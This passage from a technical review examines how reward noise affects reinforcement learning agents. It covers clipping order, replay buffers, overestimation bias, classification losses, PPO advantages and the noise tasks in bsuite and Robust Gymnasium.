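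Symlog has the same problem if the network learns the compressed values with a squared-error loss. The 0-or-100 gamble would average (0 + 4.62)/2 = 2.31, which converts back to about 9. For rewards and returns, which may be random, DreamerV3 uses a different loss. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, spaced more widely as they get larger, and its prediction is their weighted average. Each training target is split between the two nearest values so that their weighted average equals the target. A network that fitted the gamble perfectly would predict 50. An experimenter who uses symlog needs to know which loss the code applies, because only the squared-error version turns zero-mean noise into a bias.

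Sullivan and colleagues tested whether DreamerV3's techniques could replace reward clipping in PPO, using 57 Atari games and three seeds. Without clipping, the full set of techniques recovered most, but not quite all, of clipped PPO's performance, and symlog contributed by far the most. With clipping, the techniques brought no improvement. They conclude that clipping is a strong baseline. *Return-based Scaling* likewise reports a significantly higher mean score with clipping than with the alternatives it tested.

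### Whether clipping is still the default

In 2023, Sullivan and colleagues described clipping as typical of earlier Atari work. How common it is in work from 2025 and 2026 is less clear. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) presents DreamerV3, which uses symlog targets, as a representative agent that performs strongly on Atari. Other recent agents build on DQN or PPO code, which may clip rewards even if the paper doesn't mention it. It is safer to treat an agent's reward processing as unknown until the code or the list of settings confirms it.

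Clipping also changes how large a given noise scale is relative to the rewards. Noise with σ = 1 is as large as the largest clipped reward in any game, but only 4 per cent of the unclipped reward for a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Reward scale without any noise

Changing the scale of the rewards can ruin an agent by itself. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards of Catch, a small test game, by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and trained A2C with 12 seeds at each scale. The scores below are on the original scale:

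| Reward multiplier | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

None of the multipliers changes the best policy, but A2C learned almost nothing with the smallest or the largest. Pop-Art fixed this for large rewards but not for small ones. Most reward noise changes the scale of rewards far less than these multipliers do. Flipping the sign of 30 per cent of rewards, for example, multiplies their average by 0.4, and these results don't show that a change of that size matters.

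PPO code for continuous control often rescales rewards automatically. Hafner and colleagues' PPO baseline normalises rewards and then clips them at 10 standard deviations. Suppose the code divides each reward by the standard deviation of single rewards, and a task gives 1 point on one step in 1,000. The standard deviation is about 0.032, so the point is rescaled to about 32 and then clipped to 10. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 1 raises the standard deviation to about 1, so the point stays near 1. The noise therefore shrinks the true signal to a tenth of its size in the clean run, as well as scattering the rewards. PPO's separate normalisation of advantages compensates for scale in the policy update, but the value function still learns from the smaller rewards.

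In SAC, reward scale also controls exploration, because α weighs entropy against reward. Multiplying the reward by c gives

c × reward + α × entropy = c × (reward + (α/c) × entropy)

Multiplying rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the entropy weight α by 10. Sign flips at a rate of 0.3 multiply the expected reward by 0.4, so entropy counts 2.5 times as much relative to reward. If α is fixed, the agent may score worse because it acts too randomly, even if it tolerates the random variation in rewards. A noise-free run with all rewards multiplied by 0.4 would separate the effect of the smaller scale from the effect of the variation.

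Hafner and colleagues note that SAC needs tuning in practice, especially of its entropy scale, α. Methods that adjust α to hold entropy at a fixed level are less sensitive to reward scale. But Hafner and colleagues report that, in their experience, these methods explore slowly when rewards are rare and reach lower scores when rewards are frequent.

### The order of noise and clipping

If the code keeps only the sign of the reward, as in the 2013 DQN, noise added before clipping makes a zero reward slightly positive or negative, and the sign function then turns it into +1 or -1 with equal probability. This happens whether the noise has a standard deviation of 1 or 0.000001.

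In a two-minute game of Pong, at least 1,759 of the 1,800 decisions produce no point for either player. Each of those decisions would now give a random reward of +1 or -1. The sum of these rewards averages 0 but has a standard deviation of about 42, twice the largest possible winning margin.

The table shows the reward the agent receives when Gaussian noise is added before clipping and when it is added after. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the received reward on a step whose true reward is 0, and "average" is the mean received reward on a step whose true reward is 1.

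| Order | Spread, σ = 0.1 | Average, σ = 0.1 | Spread, σ = 1 | Average, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, then add noise | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add noise, then limit to [-1, 1] | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Add noise, then take the sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The agent receives the noise that the experimenter specified only if rewards are clipped before the noise is added. Limiting the range of the noisy reward cuts off upward errors on a reward of 1 but keeps most downward ones, which lowers the average. Taking the sign of the noisy reward makes the noise on zero-reward steps equally large at every σ. In a game like Pong, where most steps have zero reward, a test from σ = 0.001 to σ = 0.3 would then repeat practically the same experiment. The results could be mistaken for high tolerance if the agent learned, or for a collapse under almost no noise if it failed.

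For uniform replacement too, it matters whether the noise is applied before or after clipping. In Ms. Pac-Man, a random draw between 0 and 1,600 nearly always becomes 1 after clipping. Replacing 10 per cent of rewards before clipping therefore raises the average reward on a zero-reward step by about 0.1, while replacing them after clipping with draws between 0 and 1 raises it by 0.05. Sign flips and deletions give the same result in either order.

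Training code usually applies such changes in wrappers, layers of code around the game that pass the reward outwards to the agent. The outermost wrapper acts last, so the noise wrapper has to sit outside the clipping wrapper for the noise to be added after clipping. Anyone building on a library such as OpenAI Baselines can check its reward wrapper to see whether it takes the reward's sign or limits its range. Wang and colleagues released their code, so readers can check the order of the wrappers before comparing new Atari results with theirs.

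Running a random policy with σ = 0.000001 and recording the rewards the learning algorithm receives will catch the worst mistake, which is taking the sign of the reward after adding the noise. On steps where no point is scored, nearly all the rewards should be tiny fractions. If they are +1 and -1 in roughly equal numbers, the code is making this mistake.

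## How reward noise travels through value estimates

In a Q-learning agent such as DQN, one false reward can distort the estimated value of states where every observed reward was correct. This is because each bootstrapped target includes the agent's own estimate for the next state, which may already be wrong. The size of the errors depends on the noise, the learning rate, the discount factor and how often the agent reuses stored data.

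### One false reward in the corridor

In the three-square corridor with γ = 0.9, the correct estimates for going right are 1 from C, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A. An agent that already has these estimates leaves through the exit, noise adds 0.8 to its reward of 1, and the agent stores 1.8 in its replay buffer. When it later samples this transition, the target is 1.8 because no state follows the exit. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the update moves the estimate for C a tenth of the way to the target, from 1 to 1.08.

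When the agent next samples the step from B to C, the stored reward is correctly 0, but the target is 0.9 × 1.08 = 0.972 instead of 0.9. The estimate for B rises to about 0.907, and a later update passes a smaller error to A. If the error at C lasted long enough, B would end up with 90 per cent of it and A with 81 per cent.

In a neural network, fitting the false target for C also changes the estimates for states that look similar. However, DQN computes its targets with a copy of the network that it refreshes only occasionally, every 8,000 steps in the settings of *Stop Regressing* by Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024). The error therefore enters B's targets only after one refresh and A's only after another.

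Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same spread in terms of variance. The variance of a target is the variance of the reward, plus that of the discounted next value, plus twice the covariance of the two. They replaced each observed reward with a reward estimator's output and learned more accurate values in a five-state chain with random rewards, even at high learning rates.

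### The replay buffer repeats each error

With its standard settings, DQN draws 32 transitions after every 4 steps, so it replays each transition 8 times on average (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, *Prioritized Experience Replay*, 2015). A larger buffer doesn't change this average, because each transition stays longer but is less likely to come up in any one draw. An agent that draws 256 transitions at every step, a common choice for SAC, replays each one about 256 times if it stays in the buffer long enough.

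A stored reward has the same error each time it is replayed. If the agent samples the stored 1.8 eight times in a row, the estimate for C rises to 1.46, which includes 57 per cent of the error. Eight separate visits to the exit would produce eight different errors, which would partly cancel. If the estimate starts out correct, the standard deviation of its error after eight updates is about 0.57σ with one reward replayed eight times and 0.21σ with eight new rewards.

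The noise therefore has to be added when the agent collects the reward. If the code instead draws new noise each time the agent samples a transition, eight samples of the same transition have eight different errors, whose average has a standard deviation of only 0.35σ. This makes the test much milder at the same nominal σ.

The number of replays per transition also varies widely around the average of eight. With random sampling, about 4 per cent of transitions are replayed three times or fewer, and about 3 per cent are replayed 14 times or more. The earliest transitions are replayed most often because the buffer is still small. In Farebrother and colleagues' settings, where learning starts after 20,000 steps, each of these is replayed about 31 times. Fujita (2025), in *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, evened out the counts by going through the buffer in shuffled order. With 10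 seeds and no added reward noise, DQN's average score rose on 9 of 10 Atari games, though only two of the gains were statistically significant. Shuffling stops some reward errors from counting more than others, but replaying a stored error still doesn't average it out.

Prioritised replay can make the problem worse because it favours transitions with a large error, meaning a large gap between the target and the current estimate, and a noisy reward can create such a gap. Schaul and colleagues warn that the simplest version, which always replays the transition with the largest error, is sensitive to noise spikes, and that bootstrapping can increase this sensitivity. Their proportional version selects transitions with probability proportional to the size of the error raised to the power 0.6, so a transition with ten times the error is about four times as likely to be selected. They expected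 a version based on the rank of each error to be more robust, because a single extreme value can't dominate it.

### How far an estimate drifts

The simplest case is a single state that leads back to itself, with a true reward of 0 and new Gaussian noise ε at every step. Each update is

V ← V + α(ε + γV − V)

An existing error shrinks by the factor 1 − α(1 − γ), while the new noise adds α²σ² to the variance. The two effects balance at

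variance = ασ² / [(1 − γ)(2 − α(1 − γ))] ≈ ασ² / (2(1 − γ))

With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the exact formula gives a standard deviation of 0.23 for γ = 0 and about 2.2 for γ = 0.99. Bootstrapping makes the error almost ten times larger because old errors last longer. An error takes about 7 updates to halve when γ = 0 and about 690 when γ = 0.99.

The agent's choice of actions doesn't necessarily become ten times less reliable, because the actions' value estimates can share the same error. Suppose the state has two actions, both leading back to it, and the agent updates both at every step. Both targets use the same estimate of the next state's value, so any error in it cancels when the agent compares the actions. The difference between the two actions' estimates has a standard deviation of 0.32 for any γ. Bootstrapped errors do more harm when the actions lead to different states, whose estimates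 contain different errors.

Halving the learning rate α roughly halves the variance, but learning takes about twice as long. A test that uses a learning rate tuned for clean rewards may therefore underestimate how much noise the algorithm could tolerate. The formula is not exact for DQN, because one update to a neural network changes the estimates of many states by different amounts.

### One-step, three-step and full-return targets

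An agent can also add up several observed rewards before using its own estimate. A three-step target is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ max Q, and a full-return target uses only observed rewards. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off in which full returns have low bias but high variance, while one-step targets have low variance but inherit any bias in the agent's estimates.

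The table applies this to the one-state loop, with α = 0.1, σ = 1 and γ = 0.99. Both spreads are standard deviations, and each update uses rewards that no earlier update has used.

| Target | Spread of one target's reward noise | Weight on the old estimate | Updates to halve an old error | Long-run spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1.0 | 0.99 | 693 | 2.2 |
| Three-step | 1.7 | 0.97 | 233 | 2.2 |
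| Full return | 7.1 | 0 | 7 | 1.6 |

A single full return contains seven times as much noise as a one-step target, but full returns give an estimate with a smaller spread because old errors fade quickly. This comparison favors full returns, since each of their updates uses hundreds of new rewards. If the agent moves along one run and reuses rewards in overlapping targets, the long-run spread is 3.9 for three-step targets and 6.8 for full returns. The better target therefore depends on how much data the agent has.

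Fedus and colleagues varied the randomness of the game with "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the previous action, instead of adding noise to the reward. They enlarged DQN's buffer from 1 million to 10 million transitions and tried targets of 1, 3, 5 and 7 steps. The larger buffer helped more when actions were sticky, and this difference grew with the length of the target, as one would expect if longer targets have more variance. Agents with multi-step targets still gained from the larger buffer without sticky actions, so variance explains only part of the benefit. Multi-step targets also contain rewards for actions that an older policy chose, which can bias them.

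### Why taking a maximum overestimates value

Zero-mean noise can still make the average estimate too high. DQN's target uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to contain a positive error. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz studied errors spread evenly between −b and b. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) recounts, they showed that each target is too high by up to γb(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions. The bias is largest when all the actions are equally good:

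| Number of actions | Expected maximum, uniform errors from −b to b | Expected maximum, Gaussian errors with standard deviation s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33b | 0.56s |
| 18 | 0.89b | 1.82s |

These errors are in the value estimates, so they differ in size from the errors in individual rewards. In the loop with two equally good actions, the higher estimate exceeds the average of the two by only about 0.13 when σ = 1 and α = 0.1. But bootstrapping adds this excess to every target, so it accumulates. With γ = 0.99, the average estimate settles near 13, although the true value is 0.

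The bias also takes a long time to average out. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent can end the episode with a reward of 0 or enter a state where every action's reward has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. If that state has ten actions and the agent averages the rewards for each one, it must try each action about 240 times before the expected maximum of those averages falls below 0. Until then, entering the state tends to look better than ending the episode.

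An equal bias for every action would leave the agent's choice unchanged, but actions that end the episode have no next value to overestimate. The bias therefore favours actions that keep the episode going, much as a positive constant in the reward would. Suppose leaving the corridor is worth 1, and the agent overestimates the next value by c whenever it stays for another step. Waiting one step before leaving then looks worth γ(1 + c), which is more than 1 if γ > 1/(1 + c). Thrun and Schwartz proved that Q-learning fails to learn the optimal policy under this condition, according to *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). With γ = 0.99, the condition holds when c is just over 0.01.

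### Remedies for overestimation

Double DQN picks an action with the current network and values it with an older copy. If the two networks' errors were independent, that value would no longer be too high on average. In the example with ten bad actions, the older copy's estimate would average −0.1 whichever action the agent picked. But the older copy learned from many of the same stored rewards, so the two networks share some of their errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* shows that the method reduces overestimation, but a test with noise in the stored rewards would be harder for it.

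*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trains two separate Q-functions and overestimates less than Double DQN on Atari. It normally makes half as many updates per step, which might have explained the difference. Doubling its updates lowered its scores, but it still overestimated less. These tests added no reward noise, and two Q-functions that learn from the same stored transitions would still share the errors in those transitions.

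Averaged-DQN computes its targets from the average of several recent copies of the network. If ten copies had independent errors, the expected maximum error over 18 actions would fall from 1.82s to about 0.58s. Errors that come from the same stored rewards don't average out this way.

SAC and TD3 both reduce overestimation by using the smaller of two Q-networks' estimates. Neither maximises over a list of actions, but *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3, proves that training a policy towards high estimates also leads to overestimation under some basic assumptions. If two actions have equal value and the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation s, taking the smaller estimate for each action changes the expected error in the maximum from 0.56s to −0.10s, a slight underestimate. But the two networks usually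 train on the same batches and targets, so both fit the same false rewards. Taking the smaller estimate therefore works best on errors that come from the networks themselves.

Researchers can easily confuse overestimation with a change in the average reward. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares SAC with a more pessimistic method on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, using reward noise with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the mean alone raises the value of an endless episode by 100, and in Hopper it rewards the robot for staying upright. The pessimistic method had smoother errors during training, but the test mainly measures the response to a constant bonus.

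Agents can also average the rewards themselves. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, replaced the reward in each target with a moving average and tuned α and γ. In preliminary tests, their estimates were more accurate than those of several methods designed to reduce overestimation. But averaging successive rewards makes it harder to tell which action earned each one, which could hurt learning in games where points are rare.

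### Error clipping can introduce a bias

Schaul and colleagues' agents clip both rewards and prediction errors, as DQN does. The value estimate then settles where the clipped errors average to zero, which may not be at the average target.

For example, suppose an action ends the episode and has a true reward of 1, which noise turns into −1 with probability 0.3. The average reward is then 0.4. If the agent's estimate is V, the positive error is 1 − V and the negative error is −1 − V, which clipping limits to −1. Weighted by their probabilities, the two errors balance when 0.7 × (1 − V) = 0.3, so the agent learns a value of about 0.57 instead of 0.4. Gaussian noise around a fixed target causes no bias of this kind because its positive and negative errors are symmetric.

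Error clipping can also bias the values learned from a surrogate reward that is correct on average. With true rewards of 0 and 1 and a flip rate of 0.3, the surrogate rewards are −0.75 and 1.75. For actions that end the episode, an agent with clipped errors would learn values of −0.32 and 1.32 instead of 0 and 1. These biased values still rank the better action higher. Anyone testing a surrogate reward with DQN should check whether the code clips errors.

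### Learning values by classification

Farebrother and colleagues train the value function as a classifier. In their main method, HL-Gauss, the network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, as in DreamerV3. But the values are evenly spaced, and each target becomes a bell-shaped distribution over about six of them. The network learns to match this distribution by minimising cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If the range of values is wide enough, random errors in the targets average out even when they are asymmetric, so this loss avoids the bias of error clipping.

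To test HL-Gauss under reward noise, the researchers used offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded transitions. They trained agents with CQL (conservative Q-learning), which lowers the value estimates for actions that are rare in the data, on 17 Atari games with three seeds each. They added a random number between 0 and η to every recorded reward and compared HL-Gauss with the usual squared-error loss. As η rose, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. The scores appear only in a bar chart, so readers can only estimate how much of its score each method retained.

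The noise was always positive, which complicates the result. With their discount factor of 0.99, it changes the rewards and values as follows:

| Largest addition η | Average addition per step | Standard deviation | Average increase in value for an endless episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50 |

The average addition is larger than the random variation at every η, so part of the damage may come from fitting much higher values. The addition also favours policies that prolong the game. For two other classification methods, Farebrother and colleagues set a value range from −10 to 10. If HL-Gauss had the same range in this test, it couldn't represent an increase of 50, which the squared-error network had to try to fit. Repeating the test with η/2 subtracted from every reward would show how much of HL-Gauss's advantage comes from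 handling random errors.

Farebrother and colleagues' other evidence about noise is mixed. According to the paper's text, HL-Gauss outperformed squared error on 60 games with sticky actions, and the two were about equal without sticky actions. The figure caption gives the opposite result, with HL-Gauss ahead only when the game is deterministic. In another offline test, most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared when the target used the estimated value of the next recorded action instead of the highest estimated value. They take this as evidence that HL-Gauss copes better with constantly changing targets. But the change also removes the bias from taking a maximum, so the test doesn't show whether changing targets or this bias matters more.

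Later work offers more support for the choice of loss than evidence about noise. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory that a small average absolute error is a better guarantee of a good policy than a small squared error, and that cross-entropy is better suited to reducing absolute error. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) points out that random and changing targets make it hard to set the value range in advance. Its method learns the range during training and matches HL-Gauss agents on most continuous-control tasks.

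*Start Classifying* (2026) applies HL-Gauss to the value function of PPO when training language models on mathematics problems. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on five test sets rose from 15.88 to 18.74 per cent. A version with only two classes scored 15.50 per cent, so classification alone doesn't explain the gain. The rewards came from an automatic check of the answers, with no added noise.

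*Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) provides a more direct test, comparing several ways of learning from noisy temporal difference errors, including those caused by noisy rewards. On HalfCheetah, the standard version and one alternative lost much of their performance, while the proposed method and another alternative held up about equally well. The proposed method's advantage was that it also did well on a second task, where the two alternatives ranked differently.

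### How PPO differs

PPO's targets don't take a maximum over actions, so zero-mean noise doesn't cause the same overestimation. A false reward can affect several updates in quick succession, but PPO keeps no replay buffer, so it doesn't reuse that reward hundreds of thousands of steps later.

Noise still enters the advantages. PPO usually estimates them with generalised advantage estimation, which adds up one-step errors:

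advantage = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, where δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the sum gives to later steps. With γ = 0.99, the reward noise in each advantage has a standard deviation of σ when λ = 0, about 2.9σ when λ = 0.95 and 7.1σ when λ = 1. Romoff and colleagues describe PPO's value function as mainly a baseline that reduces variance. With λ = 1, an error in the baseline at a state shifts the advantages of all actions there equally and doesn't change the average direction of the policy update. With a smaller λ, errors in the value estimates for later states can bias that direction.

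Many PPO implementations then normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which scales useful differences and noise alike. If the true advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and independent noise has a standard deviation of 2.9, normalisation shrinks the useful part to about a third of its size in a clean run. The policy learns more slowly, and PPO has to average over more steps to find the better actions.

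## Small diagnostic tests that raise the noise step by step

When an agent scores badly on an Atari game with noisy rewards, the cause may be the noise, but it may also be clipped rewards, repeated errors from the replay buffer, overestimated values or poor exploration. On a small task, an experimenter can hold everything else fixed, raise the noise scale σ in steps, and see within minutes at what noise level learning starts to fail.

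### The noise tasks in bsuite

Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a set of such tasks, known as bsuite. Five of them test basic learning:

- **Bandit:** the agent picks one of eleven arms, which pay fixed rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
- **MNIST:** the agent names the handwritten digit in an image and receives +1 or -1.
- **Catch:** the agent moves along the bottom row of a 10-by-5 grid to catch a falling block.
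- **CartPole:** the agent balances a pole on a cart.
- **Mountain Car:** the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill.

Each task also has a version with Gaussian reward noise at σ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. The clean version runs with 20 seeds. The noisy version divides 20 seeds among the five noise scales, which leaves four for each, too few for a firm claim about any single σ. (A parallel set of tasks multiplies the rewards instead of adding noise.)

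No test run takes more than 30 minutes, so the 100 clean and 100 noisy runs need at most 100 hours of processor time, or a little over eight hours on a 12-core machine. Osband and colleagues put the cost of running DQN on the whole suite at under $6 in August 2019.

Their paper lists 10,000 episodes for each of these tasks. The suite's code page, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, warns that the number may vary between experiments, and each task has a property that returns the required number. The page also warns that a code change alters agents' scores, so anyone comparing a new agent with published results should rerun the old agents on the current code.

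### A score that counts slow learning

The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on regret, the reward an agent misses compared with perfect play. Random play defines 0 and perfect play defines 1:

score = 1 − (agent's regret / random play's regret)

The regret covers all of training, so slow learning lowers the score even if the final policy is perfect. An agent that played at random for 4,000 episodes and perfectly for the next 6,000 would score 0.6, but its retained score would be 1 if the experimenter tested only its final policy. A drop in a bsuite score can therefore mean that noise delayed learning, prevented it, or did some of both.

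### How many pulls the bandit needs

The bandit is simple enough to calculate how much data a given σ demands. Suppose an agent pulls each of two arms n times. The difference between their average rewards has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level detects a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, and to detect a real difference 80 per cent of the time, that difference has to equal about 2.80 standard errors. For two arms whose rewards differ by Δ, this gives

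n = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7σ² / Δ²

The best two arms in the bandit differ by 0.1, so n is about 1,570σ²:

| Noise scale σ | Pulls of each arm | Pulls of both arms | Share of 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 32 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 142 | 284 | 3% |
| 1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 31% |
| 3 | 14,130 | 28,260 | 283% |
| 10 | 157,000 | 314,000 | 3,140% |

Each episode is one pull, so at σ = 3 and σ = 10 the budget is far too small for any algorithm to meet this standard.

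An agent doesn't need statistical significance to pick an arm, though. If it split all 10,000 pulls between the best two arms, it would rank them correctly about 95 per cent of the time at σ = 3 and 69 per cent of the time at σ = 10. But it would then have no pulls left to use the result, and a real agent also has to rule out the other nine arms.

An agent that always mistook the second-best arm for the best would still score 0.8, on a scale where random play (average reward 0.5) scores 0 and the best arm (average reward 1) scores 1. Avoiding bad arms is also much easier than finding the best one. Telling the best arm from one with an average reward of 0.5 takes 1/25 as much data as telling it from the second-best, or about 565 pulls of each arm at σ = 3. At σ = 10, it still takes about 12,600 pulls in total. No agent can reliably approach a perfect score at the two highest noise scales,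 but a good one can still do much better than chance.

### What the agents scored

Osband and colleagues tested DQN, Bootstrapped DQN and a version of A2C with a recurrent network, which lets it remember earlier steps. Bootstrapped DQN trains several Q-networks on different random selections of the data and follows a randomly chosen one in each episode. The researchers say that DQN does quite well under noise, that Bootstrapped DQN is mostly identical to DQN except in exploration, and that A2C is usually worse.

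Hafner and colleagues published scores for each task, averaged over all five noise scales. Each cell below gives the clean score, the noisy score and, in brackets, the retained score calculated from them. The calculation also uses the published scores for random play, which are 0.05 on MNIST, 0.04 on CartPole, 0.10 on Mountain Car and 0 on the other two.

| Task | DQN | Bootstrapped DQN | Recurrent actor-critic |
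|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.93 → 0.71 (76%) | 0.98 → 0.80 (82%) | 1.00 → 0.63 (63%) |
| MNIST | 0.85 → 0.38 (41%) | 0.85 → 0.34 (36%) | 0.56 → 0.22 (33%) |
| Catch | 0.92 → 0.58 (63%) | 0.99 → 0.68 (69%) | 0.87 → 0.27 (31%) |
| CartPole | 0.85 → 0.82 (96%) | 0.69 → 0.69 (100%) | 0.40 → 0.20 (44%) |
| Mountain Car | 0.93 → 0.89 (95%) | 0.93 → 0.82 (87%) | 0.10 → 0.10 (undefined) |

On the bandit, Bootstrapped DQN did well even at noise scales where it could not reliably find the best arm. It scored 0.80 overall, so it must have averaged at least 0.5 at σ = 3 and σ = 10, even if it scored a perfect 1 at the three lowest noise scales. By the same reasoning, DQN averaged at least 0.28 at σ = 3 and σ = 10.

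MNIST was the hardest task for DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, partly because of the limited training budget. Even an agent that already recognised every digit would have to learn which of ten actions went with each one. If it guessed evenly, it would try each of the 100 digit-action pairs about 100 times. At σ = 10, telling an action that earns +1 from one that earns -1 takes about 392 tries of each. The real agents also had to learn to recognise the digits from the same noisy rewards.

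CartPole was much easier because good and bad policies differ by many points per episode. If one policy balances the pole for 200 steps and another for 100, their total rewards differ by 100. Noise with σ = 3 on each step gives the longer episode's total a standard deviation of only about 42, because errors on separate steps partly cancel. On Mountain Car, the actor-critic agent scored the same with and without noise because it never learned the task, so its result is not evidence of tolerance.

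Hafner and colleagues also list results for PPO, which scored higher on the noisy bandit (0.61) than on the clean one (0.38). It scored 0.39 on the bandit with multiplied rewards, so the low clean score was probably not due to the random seeds. The noise may have stopped PPO from settling too early on a mediocre arm. On Catch, its score fell from 0.91 without noise to 0.54 with it.

### Averages that hide the breaking point

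A score averaged over five noise scales doesn't show at which scale learning fails. An agent that scored perfectly up to σ = 1 and learned nothing at σ = 3 or 10 would average 0.6, and so would one that scored 0.6 at every σ. DQN's 0.58 on Catch is consistent with either pattern. Plotting the score against σ, with the clean runs as a separate reference, would distinguish the two.

The suite's summary score for its "noise" category is even less specific, because it averages the five tasks above with three others that also involve randomness. One of these, stochastic deep sea, mainly tests exploration, because an agent must make a long series of correct moves before it finds any reward. Bootstrapped DQN scores 0.90 there and DQN scores 0, which is why Bootstrapped DQN leads the category by 0.61 to 0.51. On the five paired tasks alone, they average 0.67 and 0.68.

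DreamerV3 has the highest category score in the table, 0.62, and averages 0.68 on the five paired tasks. It did no better than DQN on this measure, although it trains a network to predict rewards, which might be expected to filter out noise.

### What later experiments with the suite found

Dwaracherla and Van Roy (2020), in *Langevin DQN*, added Gaussian noise to the updates of DQN's network weights instead of making the agent take occasional random actions. They used the same settings for every bsuite task. The new agent matched or beat DQN in every category, including noise, except the one where rewards were multiplied, where it did worse. An ensemble of seven such networks matched or beat a Bootstrapped DQN with ten, with the same exception.

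Dwaracherla and Van Roy fixed the method's assumed variance of the noise in its targets at 0.005 for the single-network agent. This is a standard deviation of about 0.07, less than the smallest reward noise in the suite. Matching this setting to the actual noise might change the result. They report the comparison only as charts by category and task, which don't show at which σ either agent began to fail.

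Osband and colleagues compared three ways of updating DQN's weights, choosing each learning rate on the clean basic tasks and keeping it for the noisy ones. Plain gradient descent did worst in every category, but learning rates tuned on clean rewards may understate how much noise each method tolerates. In *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization*, Barsce, Palombarini and Martínez (2021) developed an automatic search for hyperparameters and used bsuite as one of its test beds. Running such a search separately at each σ would show how much of the lost score comes from poorly chosen hyperparameters.

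### When a pass carries over to a larger task

A high score on the noisy tasks is evidence that an agent can average out independent, zero-mean errors within the episodes allowed, which is useful to check before a run that needs a lot of compute. If a new agent fails on the bandit at σ = 0.3, where fewer than 300 pulls are enough to tell the best two arms apart, the cause is more likely to be the code or the learning rate than a shortage of data.

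Passing these tests doesn't show that an agent tolerates noise that changes the average reward, such as sign flips. The tasks also have small observations that suit a small network, so they don't test whether a large network would memorise false rewards attached to particular Atari screens.

Agents taken from Atari code should run with reward clipping switched off, because bsuite adds noise to the reward before the agent would clip it. At σ = 10, a true reward of 1 would average only about 0.08 after clipping to between -1 and 1.

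### Noise combined with rare and delayed rewards

The noise tasks in bsuite change one thing at a time, but noise can do more damage when rewards are also rare or delayed. Rajan and colleagues built MDP Playground, another set of small tasks, to vary reward noise together with delay and sparsity.

The combination matters because it can greatly increase the data needed to tell two policies apart. Suppose a good policy earns a single point in a 100-step episode and a bad one earns nothing. If noise with σ = 1 affects only the step on which the point may arrive, the formula above requires about 16 episodes of each policy to distinguish them. If the same noise affects all 100 steps, the total reward has a standard deviation of 10, and the comparison requires about 1,570 episodes of each, or 100 times as many.

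Delay has a similar effect. If an action earns its point 20 steps later, an agent that adds up rewards until the point arrives also adds the noise from the steps in between. An agent that uses one-step targets has to pass the point back through 20 value estimates instead. Varying σ and delay together shows how much each kind of agent's performance drops.

### Reward noise in Robust Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues' Robust Gymnasium is broader, covering more than 60 tasks, most of them larger than those in bsuite. Users can add Gaussian or uniform noise to the observed reward, choose how often it occurs, and combine it with other disturbances. However, its published tests of reward noise are much less detailed than bsuite's.

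The PPO results on HalfCheetah appear only as learning curves, and the caption gives the noise scales for the same experiment as 0.1 and 0.5 in one sentence and 0.1 and 0.15 in the next. The paper also calls the second parameter of its Gaussian noise a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. If 0.15 is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.39, so anyone repeating the test should check the code.

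Over 1,000 steps, even noise with σ = 0.5 gives the episode's total reward a standard deviation of about 16, less than 1 per cent of what PPO earned in Chen and colleagues' clean runs. Gu and colleagues suggest that training with disturbances may improve scores in a clean test, but at such low noise, ordinary variation between training runs could also produce higher scores.

Gu and colleagues also tested two multi-agent versions of PPO on a HalfCheetah whose joints are divided between two agents. Both versions performed worse when disturbances affected states, actions or rewards. They also tested one of the versions with only part of the system disturbed, and its performance dropped less. They again report the results as curves, without a table of final scores.

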